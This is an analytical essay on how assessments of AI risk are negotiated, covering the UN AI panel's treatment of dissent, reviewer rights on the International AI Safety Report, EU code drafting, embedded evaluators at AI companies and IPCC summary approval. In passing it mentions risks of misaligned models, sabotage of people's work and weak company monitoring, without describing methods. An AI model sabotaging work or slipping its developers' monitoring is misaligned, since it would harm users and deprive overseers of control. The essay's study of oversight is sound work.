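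The lack of recorded dissent is also weak evidence that everyone agreed. According to Bengio, members voted on the report as a whole, so someone who rejected a single finding had to decide whether to oppose a report they otherwise supported. The published disclaimer made it easier to sign with reservations by stating that no member "is expected to endorse every single point".

Even without a veto, a member can get a sentence changed by threatening to write a dissent if the other authors badly want a report without one. This is better than a veto because the majority can refuse, keep the sentence and print the objection beside it. Members use the threat more often when the others would find a dissent more embarrassing, so chairs can weaken it by treating dissent as normal.

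### What Ressa meant by the floor

In June, Ressa told governments that "consensus has a cost". When 40 scientists have to agree, she said, "you build toward the center", and the most contested findings need the most evidence and negotiation. She said governments should therefore treat the report as "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". She used the same image at the launch on 1 July, where she called the findings "the minimum we all agree on", according to the United Nations transcript, and again in Geneva a few days later. The three separate transcripts leave little doubt that this is her view.

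However, a floor is different from a centre. In the example of the five authors, the floor is 2% and the middle estimate is 10%. The panel's leaders and its disclaimer imply at least three different rules for what went into the report:

- Ressa's "minimum we all agree on" suggests that every member accepted every finding.
- Bengio said that seeking consensus sometimes meant discussing things on which "there's a sufficient majority that agrees".
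- The disclaimer claims a "broad consensus" and says members affirm their "broad, but not unilateral, agreement", where "unilateral" is presumably a slip for "unanimous".

Ressa's description of the report as a floor holds only under the strictest of these rules. If a majority was enough, some findings may be more alarming than some members think the evidence justifies.

Her remark about contested findings should also be applied with care. Authors should ask for more evidence when a finding is contested because the studies are thin. But if a colleague's objection is enough to require more evidence, any member can raise the standard of evidence for a finding just by objecting to it. This matters more because some members' employers have a stake in the findings. The panel can reduce this problem by asking objectors what is wrong with the evidence and recording their answers.

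United Nations (2026) announced a personal message from the co-chairs, Bengio and Ressa, alongside the report. In it they warned that the race for competitive advantage was "leading the world into risks", according to Media Rights Agenda's *UN Scientific Panel Warns AI Benefits Will Depend on Governance*. A separate signed message works well for authors who want to go further than the joint text, because readers can see whose opinion it is. The other 38 members should have the same opportunity, including any who think the joint text is already too alarming.

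### The charge that the report hides disagreement

A week after the launch, Tucker and colleagues complained that the panel had presented a "smoothed broad consensus" despite its mandate to document scientific disagreements. They argued that 40 experts from different disciplines and regions will naturally disagree, and that a scientific panel is valuable because it can show where they disagree. They quoted the panel as stating that "no member endorses every point", which would mean that all 40 members rejected something in the report. The actual disclaimer is weaker and is also consistent with nobody having rejected anything.

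Part of the criticism is clearly right. Ressa told the Geneva meeting "We fought", according to the United Nations' *Setting the Scene* transcript. At the June briefing, she had assured governments that when a member could not support some wording, "that dissent stays visible". Other panel members may have been able to see the dissent, but the published report has no dissent note, and its account of how the panel worked does not identify which findings members disputed.

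The executive summary also contains sentences that people with very different views could sign. One is that the gap between AI capabilities and the means of managing risk "may lead to catastrophic outcomes", with no probability or confidence level attached. An author who puts the chance at 1% and another who puts it at 50% could both accept this.

Tucker and colleagues do not show that the panel weakened or strengthened any particular finding to satisfy someone. They name no sentence that changed between drafts, and outsiders have no drafts to compare. The panel may simply have written general sentences because it had six weeks, and agreeing on a general sentence is much quicker than setting out two positions with the evidence for each. The full report due in 2027 will be a fairer test, since its authors will have had more time.

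The panel left some scientific conflicts visible, especially in economics. Presenting her working group's findings in Geneva, Loreto Bravo said some American evidence showed relative falls in employment among young workers in occupations exposed to AI, but Danish evidence showed almost no effect so far on employment, hours or wages. Her group kept both results rather than averaging them, and concluded that outcomes depend partly on institutions, sectors and skills as well as on the technology.

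Still, this is a disagreement between published studies, which is easier to report than one between colleagues because the panel can describe both findings without any member having to admit to being in the minority. The mandate covers both kinds of disagreement. Readers need to know about disagreement among the panel's members because forty experts who have read the same studies may still draw different conclusions from them.

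The co-chairs had explained the panel's approach before this criticism appeared. Bengio told reporters at the launch that truth and preferences are different and that mixing them distorts the truth, citing the "political wrangling" over the IPCC's summary. This is a good argument for leaving out policy advice, but it doesn't justify leaving out scientific disagreements, because a dispute over how likely an AI system is to ignore its instructions is about facts.

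Ressa's argument bears more directly on the complaint. She said technology had "torn us apart in different realities" and hoped the report would bring governments back to a shared one. A report full of competing views might undermine that hope by letting each government quote whichever view suited it, although governments can also quote selectively from a vague consensus.

Ressa's argument gave the panel a reason to appear united. In Geneva, she asked governments to prove that the consensus the scientists had found "can also hold for you". A printed dissent would have undermined that example, regardless of the evidence on AI. There is no sign that any member held back for this reason, but chairs who plan to present their authors' unity as a model for governments should recognise that this puts pressure on the authors to appear united.

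### Four ways to write down a disagreement

Suppose 40 authors estimate the chance that attackers using AI will black out a large city for a week within five years. Twenty-eight say about 3%, because they expect power companies to use AI to find and fix weaknesses first. The other 12 say about 25%, because many power companies are slow to update their equipment. All 40 could sign the sentence "AI may increase risks to electricity supplies", but most of them probably believed that before they started.

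The authors can report that their estimates run from 3% to 25%. This is quick and shows how much they disagree. But the range alone doesn't show whether the 40 authors are split between those two figures or spread evenly across the range, so they should also say how many hold each view. An average would be worse because it comes to 9.6%, which none of them believes.

**Authors who disagree can give a separate estimate for each scenario.** They can write that the chance is about 3% if power companies fix newly found weaknesses within weeks, and about 25% if they take a year. Readers then know what the disagreement is about and what evidence would help settle it. Bengio told reporters that economists who disagree about AI's effects usually expect the technology to develop differently. A chapter on jobs could therefore give separate conclusions for AI progress that stalls, continues or accelerates.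 This takes more space, and a view held by two authors can look as strong as one held by 38 unless the text says how many hold each view.

Sometimes the minority thinks the majority has asked the wrong question, and no range or scenario will capture that. A short minority note printed beside the finding lets them explain what they reject and why. Readers are more likely to miss a note at the back of the report, and many never get beyond the summary. Signed notes help readers check for conflicts of interest, but members who fear an employer or government may stay silent unless they can write anonymously. The chair could offer anonymity on condition that the note states any relevant interest.

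**Stating the threshold for consensus.** The authors can agree before drafting that a finding counts as consensus if, say, 30 of the 40 accept it in a private vote. The 3% estimate has only 28 supporters and would fall short. How the report treats findings that fall short matters more than the exact threshold. If the report leaves them out, it omits the disputed risks that readers may most need to know about, much as happened with the ice sheet. If the authors must print them as unresolved, with the number of authors on each side, nobody can remove a risk from the report just by refusing to agree.

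The UK government publishes a useful drafting rule for the International AI Safety Report: it should acknowledge where and why experts disagree. The "why" is important because it obliges authors to explain disagreements as well as note them. But someone has to enforce a rule like this. The IPCC's procedures also told authors to describe differing scientific views, yet when the InterAcademy Council reviewed the organisation in 2010, it still recommended that authors document the range of views they had considered. It also recommended that the review editors, who oversee how authors respond to comments, check that properly documented alternative views had received due consideration.

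An AI panel could make this check easier by asking each author for a private estimate on the main questions before drafting starts. An editor who isn't writing the chapter could then compare these estimates with the finished text. If the authors' estimates ranged from 2% to 40% but they wrote only that the harm "may" occur, the editor should ask whether they have since come to agree or have just stopped mentioning the disagreement.

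## Taking comments from governments and companies

Before publishing, authors usually send a draft to the governments that asked for it and the companies it describes. These reviewers often know things the authors don't, but they may also benefit from softer wording. Their rights over the text largely determine whether they can get it without good evidence.

### Comments, replies, edits and vetoes

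People tend to call all of this "review", but reviewers can have very different powers:

| Right | What the reviewer can do | What happens if the authors disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Comment | Send objections and suggestions | The authors keep their text and need not explain |
| Reasoned reply | Send comments and get a written answer to each | The authors keep their text but have to defend it |
| Edit | Change the text, alone or by winning a vote | The change goes in anyway |
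| Veto | Keep a sentence or the whole report from being issued | Nothing appears until the reviewer agrees |

A right to a reasoned reply creates a record of how the authors responded to reviewers, without giving reviewers control over the wording. If a ministry asks the authors to delete a figure and they agree, they have to write down why, and few authors would want to admit in writing that they did it because the ministry asked.

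The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed letting an advisory council revise the language of the UN AI panel's report if two-thirds of the council's members backed an amendment. The council would also have approved the final report, by consensus if possible and by a two-thirds vote if not. In a council of 30, any 20 members could have reworded a finding over the scientists' objections, and any 11 could have blocked the report. The initiative hoped this would encourage political support, and it might have, but governments did not adopt the idea.

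Some rights give more control over a report than they seem to. A company with the right to redact a report can edit it, though only by deleting text, and a right to delay publication lets its holder block publication temporarily.

### Who decides the wording of the International AI Safety Report

The procedures that the UK government published in February 2024 give Yoshua Bengio, the report's chair, the final decision on its scope, writers and wording. An Expert Advisory Panel of government nominees advises him and gives feedback on drafts. It must meet at least twice while the writers are working on a report.

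If panel members disagree about the content, the chair and the secretariat first try to bring them to a consensus. If that fails, the chair decides. Members then see a near-final version, and those who still disagree can have their view noted in a footnote or an appendix. Members can therefore comment and record dissent, but they can't edit or veto the text. The procedures don't require the chair to explain why he rejected a comment.

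Twenty-nine countries nominated members of the panel for the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, according to its web page. The United States was not among them. Bengio and colleagues write that the panel gave "technical feedback only". This restriction is useful because, under it, a minister's dislike of a finding is not a valid comment. But a nominee can still describe the same finding as insufficiently supported, and sometimes that will be true.

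The UK government also expects panel members to share and promote the findings in their own countries, which gives them some informal influence. Authors who want officials in Brazil or Canada to read a report have a reason to stay on good terms with those countries' nominees, even though the nominees cannot veto any of the text.

Outside specialists reviewed the early drafts. The writers then sent a consolidated draft to the advisory panel, to a group of senior academics, and to representatives of industry and civil society, and used their feedback "where appropriate". This order is sensible because the specialists comment before anyone with a political or commercial interest can change the text.

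The 2026 edition names 18 industry reviewers and about 30 from civil society. The distinction is not always clear, as the civil society list includes NASSCOM, the trade association of India's technology industry. At least five organisations on that list, including the Centre for the Governance of AI and SaferAI, also had a staff member on the writing team. No writer listed a major AI developer as their affiliation. The large developers could therefore only comment on the text, while some campaigning and research groups could also help write it.

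This arrangement is reasonable because a developer's employees would otherwise be writing about their own products. But research groups have interests too, and a company that felt outnumbered could fairly ask how the writers handled its comments.

Under the procedures, the process should be "open and publicly known", but nobody has to publish the comments or the replies. The 2026 edition lists the reviewers but not what they asked for. Nobody outside the process can therefore tell whether a company had a sentence softened, whether the company was right to ask, or which objections the writers turned down. Readers are assured that the writers had full discretion, and so made each decision themselves, but they can't see what persuaded the writers.

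Under the 2024 procedures, the secretariat collates the panel's comments and coordinates the edits. In 2026 its staff came from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and from Mila, the Quebec research institute to which Bengio belongs. Britain also has a nominee on the panel. There is no sign that the staff favoured anyone, but unlike the public, they saw the whole exchange.

If the report printed dissenting views, readers could see part of that exchange. The contents page of the 2026 edition shows no appendix for differing views, although individual notes could still appear as footnotes. The option to print dissent was written for the first report, and the UK government was still describing it in July 2025, when work on the next report had begun. As with the UN panel, if nobody used the option, that would be only weak evidence that everyone agreed.

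### How the EU's list of systemic risks changed

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". A voluntary code of practice, drafted by independent experts between late 2024 and July 2025, sets out how they can comply. The code is mainly a set of rules, but it also contains a risk assessment, because it names the risks that every signatory must treat as systemic.

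| Version | The core list | Fundamental rights, such as privacy and freedom from discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | Six risks | Covered in part, through large-scale discrimination |
| Second draft, December 2024 | Includes nuclear risks and loss of human oversight | In a second group of "additional risks for consideration" |
| Third draft, March 2025 | Includes neither discrimination nor privacy | Optional |
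| Final text, July 2025 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation | Still off the core list, but developers must also look for other systemic risks |

According to the *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), its drafters took comments through a survey, working groups and separate workshops for model providers. They said this feedback led to "substantial changes" to the text.

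Their stated reason for moving fundamental rights, as the law firm Gilbert + Tobin summarises it, was that developers of general-purpose models don't know about many of the ways other companies use the models, so the companies that build an application should be responsible if it infringes someone's rights.

Civil society groups were not persuaded. The digital rights organisation CDT pointed out in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) that the Act itself gives harmful bias, discrimination and loss of privacy as examples of systemic risk. CDT thought the drafters had read the law too narrowly by counting a risk as systemic only if a model's most advanced capabilities cause it. On that reading, bias in a model that screens job applicants across Europe might not count, because a much weaker model could be just as biased.

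The drafters' reason is a good basis for deciding who should do the work. Developers and the companies that use their models can properly bargain over that, as they can over deadlines, paperwork and the number of commitments. But the reason doesn't show that large-scale discrimination is not a systemic risk. The drafters used an argument about who should have which duties to change a list that readers would take as a statement of what is dangerous.

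It is harder to say whether this was drift. The evidence on discrimination can't have changed much in the four months between the first draft and the third, so the change must have had another cause. That could equally have been company pressure or the drafters' honest reading of a badly worded definition. The drafters could have avoided this doubt by stating in one sentence that large-scale discrimination is a systemic risk and assigning the duty to assess it in another. Negotiators could then have argued over the duty without altering the statement about risk.

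The *Joint letter on behalf of Civil Society participants* (2025) noted that the third draft's commitment to outside assessment covered only the systemic risks that providers had identified themselves. It warned that providers could also refuse to give their business customers information about optional risks the providers had not selected. A developer that never selects discrimination therefore produces little evidence about it, and whoever later revises the list of risks may take the lack of evidence to mean that the risk is small.

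Copyright was a simpler case. Rightsholders and AI companies disagreed over what developers owe the people whose work they train on, and the drafters addressed this in a separate section that applies to every provider. This was legitimate bargaining, since nobody had to change a risk estimate to settle it.

When the final code appeared, industry groups mostly called it too restrictive and civil society groups said the drafters had deferred too much to technology companies, according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Brando Benifei, who had helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, said that providers had "obtained important concessions" and that lawmakers had secured provisions on fundamental rights and copyright. Such bargaining is normal for a negotiated rule but would be worrying in a risk assessment. Complaints from both sides do not show that the core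 list is right.

### Evaluators working inside AI companies

An AI company has much more power over an evaluator who works in its offices, because it is the subject of the report, the main source of evidence and the reviewer of the draft. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) observe in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that frontier companies largely control what evaluators assess, who does the testing and what becomes public. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised outside evaluators access like an employee's. The publication terms that followed differ in some important ways.

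METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, has worked with Anthropic under both older and newer terms. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed that Anthropic could veto their review or redact any part of it. Anthropic did neither, and the reviewers made only minor changes that didn't alter their conclusions. The threat of a veto can still lead reviewers to soften their findings in advance, but this review shows little sign of that. The reviewers called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend).

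The review also shows how much withheld evidence can matter. METR's best guess was that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low, as Anthropic had said. But examples that Anthropic had left out of its public report led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Even a careful reader of the public report alone would have had too favourable an impression of the monitoring.

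Boero (2026) explains in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that, under the terms announced in October, six METR staff work at Anthropic and the company can't veto their reports. Anthropic can still redact non-public information. In return, METR may disclose that information was redacted and whether any finding depended significantly on it, according to METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026).

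OpenAI announced its own programme, with four assessors, on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers, has six people at OpenAI for four months. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Apollo's terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has a six-week pilot and gives its terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

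| Evaluator | What the company can take out | What the evaluator can tell readers |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Any non-public information | Whether Anthropic redacted anything, and whether findings depended on it |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Confidential information, on request, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable | How redactions affect the conclusions and readers' ability to judge them |
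| Transluce at OpenAI | Intellectual property and other non-public information, on request, and all results about models used only inside OpenAI | Whether the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions |

The terms for the other two assessors are harder to compare. METR can set its own priorities within one large training run that OpenAI selected. Goodfire, which analyses the inner workings of models, will publish some of what it learns, but its main audience is OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work, which can be valuable to OpenAI without being an independent assessment.

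Apollo's rule against removing a finding merely because it is unfavourable is the best clause in these agreements. It still allows removal for confidentiality, the reason companies usually give, but rules out the kind of removal that would produce drift. The rule is hard to enforce, though, because the evidence behind an unfavourable finding is often confidential too.

Transluce may not publish its results on models the public can't use, which is a broader restriction than a redaction. Companies invite evaluators inside partly to examine those models. Transluce's complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can at least act on a problem, although readers have to trust that it will.

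### What a redaction can hide

An evaluator's conclusion needs more protection from redaction than the evidence does. Suppose an evaluator starts with a 10% probability of some harm, which is odds of 1/9. Two independent findings each triple the odds and two others each cut them to a third, so the final estimate is still 10%. If the company redacts one of the alarming findings, a reader who combines the rest gets odds of 1/27, or about 4%. If the evaluator can still publish the 10% estimate, the reader has the right number but can't check it.

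A company's choice of words can have the same effect. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares Anthropic's public and private statements about how much AI was speeding up its research. The public report in August described the speed-up as "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate of just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

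The public sentence was a fair summary of the central estimate, and Anthropic's own doubts pointed towards a lower figure. But the sentence left out the uncertainty. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Outsiders learned about the difference because METR could see both versions and publish its objection.

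They still can't check most of the evidence. On 4 December, White (2026), who heads Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, wrote to a House of Commons committee that had asked about the redactions in METR's report on research speed. White declined to give the committee the full text, saying that the missing information was commercially sensitive and could accelerate other AI developers. "We accept that this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work", White added. The reason is plausible, since a detailed account of how to speed up AI research would be useful to competitors. It also suits Anthropic's business, and only someone who has read the redacted passages could say how many of them needed to be removed.

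### Delay and access

Companies can also ask for time to fix problems before findings are published. According to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI's principles for outside assessors, published in September, include such a delay. This makes sense for a security flaw that attackers could use, but much less for a conclusion that a company's tests are poor, which gives attackers little help and may matter most to readers before the next model comes out.

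A company has less need to edit evaluators' reports if it limits the evidence they can see. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who is not on an approved list. None of the assessors can read the company's internal messages. Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

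By early December, Apollo and OpenAI were arguing about the scope of the assessment. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as covering "one part of one model's training". OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. Outsiders can't yet judge who is right, but they know about the dispute because Apollo had secured the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, which it calls "meta-transparency" (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, Apollo Research, 2026). Transluce also plans to report what access it requested and which requests OpenAI declined.

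All these rights come from agreements that the companies entered voluntarily. An evaluator who fights hard over a redaction may not get a second contract, so even a company without a veto has some influence over the text. Laws could reduce this influence. Kalkar and colleagues note that Illinois will require large frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits from 2028, so a developer there could change auditors but not avoid an audit.

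### Leaving a record of the review

The most useful thing an organiser can do is publish a log of the comments with the finished report, as the IPCC does. Each entry should include the sentence as drafted, the comment, the organisation that sent it, and the authors' decision and reason. Readers could then see whether the changes companies obtained were mostly corrections, and whether they all shifted the report in the same direction. Some reviewers will be less candid in public, so the organiser can let them send confidential facts separately, provided the log still shows that they did so and whether the text changed as a result.

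Reviewers should have to give reasons as well. They can use a simple form to mark whether the problem is a factual error, missing evidence, unclear wording or confidential material, and to say what would fix it. An objection that fits none of these categories is probably about the reviewer's interests. Replying to a thousand comments at ten minutes each would take one person about 167 hours, or four weeks, which may be less than organisers fear. Authors can group comments that make the same point.

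Each redaction should be marked where it occurs and labeled with the type of information removed. The evaluator should also say whether the missing material makes the risk look larger or smaller. METR's remark about the withheld examples was valuable because it showed which, whereas the statement "our conclusions depend on redacted evidence" alone does not. If a company redacts extensively, someone it does not employ should read the full text under a confidentiality agreement and report whether each redaction was justified.

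When a report changes after a review, the reviewer can publish a comparison. METR (2026) did this in March for Anthropic's report on the risk that its model Claude Opus 4.6 would sabotage people's work. METR released its reviews of two versions of the report, with an appendix describing the process and how the reviews differed. In an earlier exchange, described by METR (2025), both Anthropic's report and METR's review went through several revisions. These probably improved both documents, but readers need the drafts or an account of the changes to know which side conceded and why.

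Every reviewer should get the same fixed period, perhaps three weeks, and the authors should publish on schedule if a reviewer has not replied. The organiser can allow an extension while a company repairs a specific security flaw, but should set an end date and publicly note that the report is late. Without an end date, a company could delay the report until the model it describes is no longer in use.

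## Approving a summary line by line

Governments have more power over the IPCC's summaries for policymakers than most reviewers have over a text. The economist Charles Kolstad, an IPCC author, said in an interview for Howard's *Data Deleted From UN Climate Report Highlight Controversies* (2014) that "any diplomat can veto any sentence".

This veto covers the summary but not the thousand or more pages behind it. The IPCC uses a different word for each kind of endorsement:

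- Approval is the line-by-line procedure, used for summaries for policymakers.
- Adoption is for the longer text of a synthesis report, which combines the findings of several earlier reports. Delegates discuss it section by section.
- Acceptance is for the underlying report. Governments agree that it is comprehensive, objective and balanced, without going through its wording.

After acceptance, authors may still change the underlying report to make it consistent with the approved summary, provided they list the changes in writing. Governments can therefore affect the report indirectly by changing the summary.

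### How a session runs

A team with about two authors from each chapter condenses the report into roughly 30 pages. Governments send written comments on this draft, and the authors then have about two weeks to revise it, partly at the venue in the days before the session opens. Delegates often receive the final version only a day before they start work, and sometimes only an hour. Hughes explains in *The Politics of Approval* (2024) that the chairs time the release carefully, because releasing the text early gives governments time to prepare a case against it, while releasing it too late means the session opens with complaints and bad feeling.

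A late release is hardest on governments with few staff. In a 2009 IPCC survey, six of the 19 developing countries and former communist economies that replied had not conducted a government review of any recent report. Their delegates would have had to assess a dense technical text more or less on arrival.

The session lasts about five days. Delegates sit in alphabetical order of country, facing a screen on which staff highlight the passage under discussion. Its authors come to the podium and explain the evidence. Delegates then ask questions or object, and the chair presses them to propose specific wording. The authors judge whether each proposal fits the underlying report.

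This gives the authors an informal veto of their own. De Pryck and Hulme (2022), in *Governmental Approval*, note that the IPCC would face severe criticism if it changed a statement without the authors' consent. But the chairs also encourage authors to compromise, and "consistent with the report" is a weak test, because making a sentence vague or leaving it out would almost always pass.

If delegates can't agree in the main hall, the chair sends them to a contact group, a scheduled meeting with one chair from a developed country and one from a developing country. Smaller disputes go to a huddle, an informal conversation at the back of the room or in a corridor. Delegates there can question the authors closely, photograph the proposed wording and send it to their capitals. The group then takes its text back to the main hall, where anyone can still reject it.

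In Madrid in 1995, the Saudi delegation missed one of these small meetings and then objected to the resulting text. When the lead author, Ben Santer, lost his temper, the head of the delegation told him that his job was "to serve the governments of the world, not to have an independent opinion". The Saudis withdrew their objection rather than be the only country named in a footnote. Missing a meeting can be a tactic, but a country with one delegate may have no choice, because several groups often meet at once.

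Progress is usually slow at first. Nearly every delegation has an opinion on the introduction, and delegates are often still on the opening paragraphs at the end of the second day. Experienced chairs listen patiently at this stage to earn trust, then use the shortage of time to hurry delegates along. Governments can stall by objecting repeatedly or reopening settled passages. Most sessions end with at least one sleepless night. The meeting in Hangzhou that approved the outlines of the next reports closed more than 30 hours late, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2025), a news service that covers environmental talks.

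Tired delegates have a good reason to cut a disputed passage, since cutting it ends the argument at once, while rewriting it might take until morning. A passage the chairs leave until the last night is therefore more likely to be cut than one delegates discuss on the second day.

### What changed in eight summaries

The most thorough study of the results is *A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries* (Mach, Freeman and colleagues, 2016). It compares the published versions of the eight summaries from the IPCC's fourth and fifth assessments with the drafts that governments received for written comment.

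| Summary | Growth in text | Words deleted for every 100 added |
|---|---|---|
| Physical science, 2007 | 25% | 7 |
| Impacts, 2007 | 17% | 47 |
| Mitigation (cutting emissions), 2007 | 53% | 11 |
| Synthesis, 2007 | 31% | 17 |
| Physical science, 2013 | 20% | 13 |
| Impacts, 2014 | 25% | 12 |
| Mitigation, 2014 | 27% | 33 |
| Synthesis, 2014 | 35% | 9 |

All eight summaries grew, including the 2007 summary on impacts and the 2014 summary on mitigation, from which governments and authors cut the most. A summary's total length is therefore a poor guide to what was cut from it. Participants remember the sessions on those two summaries as especially tense.

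Politically sensitive passages grew more often than they shrank. In the 2013 summary, the text on an apparent pause in warming went from 54 words to 128, and the text on cumulative emissions from 145 to 275. But a 2014 section on international cooperation fell from 677 words to 233. A box on the climate treaty's aim of avoiding dangerous climate change was dropped from the 2014 synthesis, although a similar box in that year's impacts summary stayed and grew by a third. Mach and colleagues think these differences depend partly on how chairs handle a session.

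Approval changed the summaries' readability less than critics of the process might expect. Four became easier to read and four became harder, as measured by the Flesch score, which rewards short words and short sentences. Most summaries also became more cohesive, linking their ideas more explicitly. They were about as readable on several measures as professionally edited summaries from the World Bank and the US government, but all except one used more abstract language.

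Mach and colleagues also classified all 886 revisions to the 2014 impacts summary. Authors had made 598 of them before the session, in response to written comments, and the other 288 came during the session itself. Each revision could have two purposes, and the mix differed between the two stages:

| Purpose | Share before the session | Share during the session |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 20% | 13% |
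| Scientific rigour | 18% | 10% |
| Emphasis and balance | 12% | 17% |
| More complete examples and concepts | 8% | 15% |
| Policy relevance | 6% | 15% |

Mach and colleagues conclude that the session makes the text more useful to its readers. The numbers are consistent with that, but also with delegates softening findings they dislike, because a delegate who wants a finding to sound less serious will ask for the same change of emphasis as one who thinks the authors have overstated it. The count also gives a corrected typing error the same weight as a change from "very likely" to "likely".

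The classification depends on the judgement of people who were close to the process. Three of the study's four authors had edited the report, and one of them, Chris Field, had co-chaired the group that wrote it. Their roles gave them detailed knowledge of why each change was made, which outsiders would lack, but also a stake in how the changes were classified.

The mitigation summary approved in 2022 grew even more, from 31 pages to 53. Hughes suspects that some governments lengthened it to keep its messages from spreading. That is possible, since a minister is less likely to read 53 pages. But the paragraphs that grew in the 2014 impacts summary did so largely through explanations and examples. Governments may have wanted the same in 2022, and the page count alone can't show why they lengthened the summary.

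During the 2022 session, observers recorded Saudi Arabia asking seven times to add "unabated" to sentences about cutting emissions. Unabated fossil fuels are burned without capturing the carbon dioxide, so adding the word turns a statement about using less oil into one that also allows oil use with carbon capture. The addition may correct a sentence, depending on what the studies behind it found, but a government that asks for the same word everywhere is probably not responding to the evidence for each sentence.

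### Who does the talking

About 100 governments attend a typical approval session, but far fewer participate much. Hughes counted how often the Earth Negotiations Bulletin mentioned each government in its reports on the three sessions in 2021 and 2022 that approved the summaries on physical science, impacts and mitigation. Around 30 countries formed an active core. The EU and its members made 24% of the recorded interventions, India 15%, Saudi Arabia 11% and the United States 9%.

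Larger delegations don't necessarily speak more. Japan has sent an average of 15 people to the sessions that approve synthesis reports and India has sent fewer than three, yet India spoke much more often in 2021 and 2022. Three small Caribbean states together made 6% of interventions, twice China's share. They often spoke in support of the authors, and one of them had brought staff from a climate research institute. Good preparation and a strong interest in the outcome can evidently make up for a small delegation, though a country still needs at least two delegates to follow parallel meetings.

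These three sessions took place online because of the pandemic, which may have affected the pattern. Bayer, Crippa and colleagues (2023) found that more countries attended the virtual meetings, but that time zone differences could sharply reduce a large delegation's contributions.

More seriously, the count leaves out what each country said in contact groups and huddles, where the hardest bargaining probably happens. The Bulletin does not report this, and it was the only news organisation allowed to observe the IPCC's 2023 session, according to The Japan Times (2023). A government may also stay quiet because another is objecting for it. Hughes points out that other countries with deep interests in fossil fuels can leave the objecting, and the resulting unpopularity, to Saudi Arabia.

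Governments may also gain influence through the summary's authors. *The Politics of National Ties in International Organization Reports* (Crippa and Bayer, 2026) examines written comments on the 2022 mitigation summary and finds that authors were more likely to accept a government's comment if they worked in that country. This held for both additions and deletions, and the changes affected substance as well as style.

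Crippa and Bayer doubt that governments directly pressure their scientists, because authors who were government employees did not favour their own governments. They suspect career incentives, such as appointments to national commissions or research money for the topics that IPCC reports highlight. The evidence for this explanation is mixed. In a survey of IPCC authors, they randomly varied which government had supposedly sent a comment, and nationality made no difference. Authors may also find comments from their own governments more persuasive simply because the officials who wrote them had consulted the same national experts and read the same studies.

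Whatever the cause, the effect helps countries with many scientists on the writing team. The United States, Germany and Britain supplied about a third of the drafting authors for the working-group summaries of the last two assessments. Developing countries that intervene heavily in the final session may partly be making up for a lack of influence earlier.

### Berlin, April 2014

The best-documented deletion happened when governments met in Berlin to approve the 2014 summary on mitigation. At the time, they were also negotiating a new climate treaty, which they hoped to conclude in Paris at the end of 2015. Under the previous agreement, the Kyoto Protocol, only developed countries had binding emissions targets. The main question for the new treaty was whether large developing economies should also take on commitments.

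The authors had grouped countries by the World Bank's four income categories. This showed that emissions from rich countries had started to level off, while those from upper-middle-income countries, such as China, were rising fast. Pidcock explains in *IPCC authors discuss how science meets politics in the latest summary* (2014) that industrialised countries disliked the suggestion that their past emissions obliged them to do more, and that emerging economies did not want a UN document to show that they accounted for most of the recent growth in emissions.

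Governments had shown this in their written comments. The IPCC removed most of the countries' names before publishing the comments, but Hughes sorted a selection by the interests they reflected. In one comment on the developed countries' side, a government called the claim that developed countries bore much of the responsibility for climate change "biased and factually incorrect", since developing countries had produced 48% of all emissions between 1850 and 2010. China complained that the draft highlighted emissions from 2000 to 2010 and neglected longer trends and emissions per person. In another comment on the developing countries' side, a government asked for the deletion of a phrase saying that these countries' emissions "have grown rapidly over the past decade".

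No one had to invent facts to make these comments. Rich countries look better in a chart that starts in 2000 and shows national totals, while poorer ones look better in a chart that starts in 1850 and divides by population. An assessment could have included both.

At the Berlin meeting, Malaysia and the Philippines led objections to a method that kept each country in one income group from 1970 to 2010, even if it had become much richer. Raman's *Contentious issues at the Berlin climate change meeting* gives an account sympathetic to the objecting countries.

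This was a reasonable scientific objection. Suppose two countries are equally poor in 1970 and each emits one unit. By 2010, one is an upper-middle-income country and emits five units, while the other is still poor and emits one. If the authors group them by 2010 income, upper-middle-income emissions have risen fivefold and low-income emissions have not changed. If they group them by 1970 income, low-income emissions have tripled, from two units to six. Both statements are true, but the first makes it look as if upper-middle-income countries had been a separate group all along.

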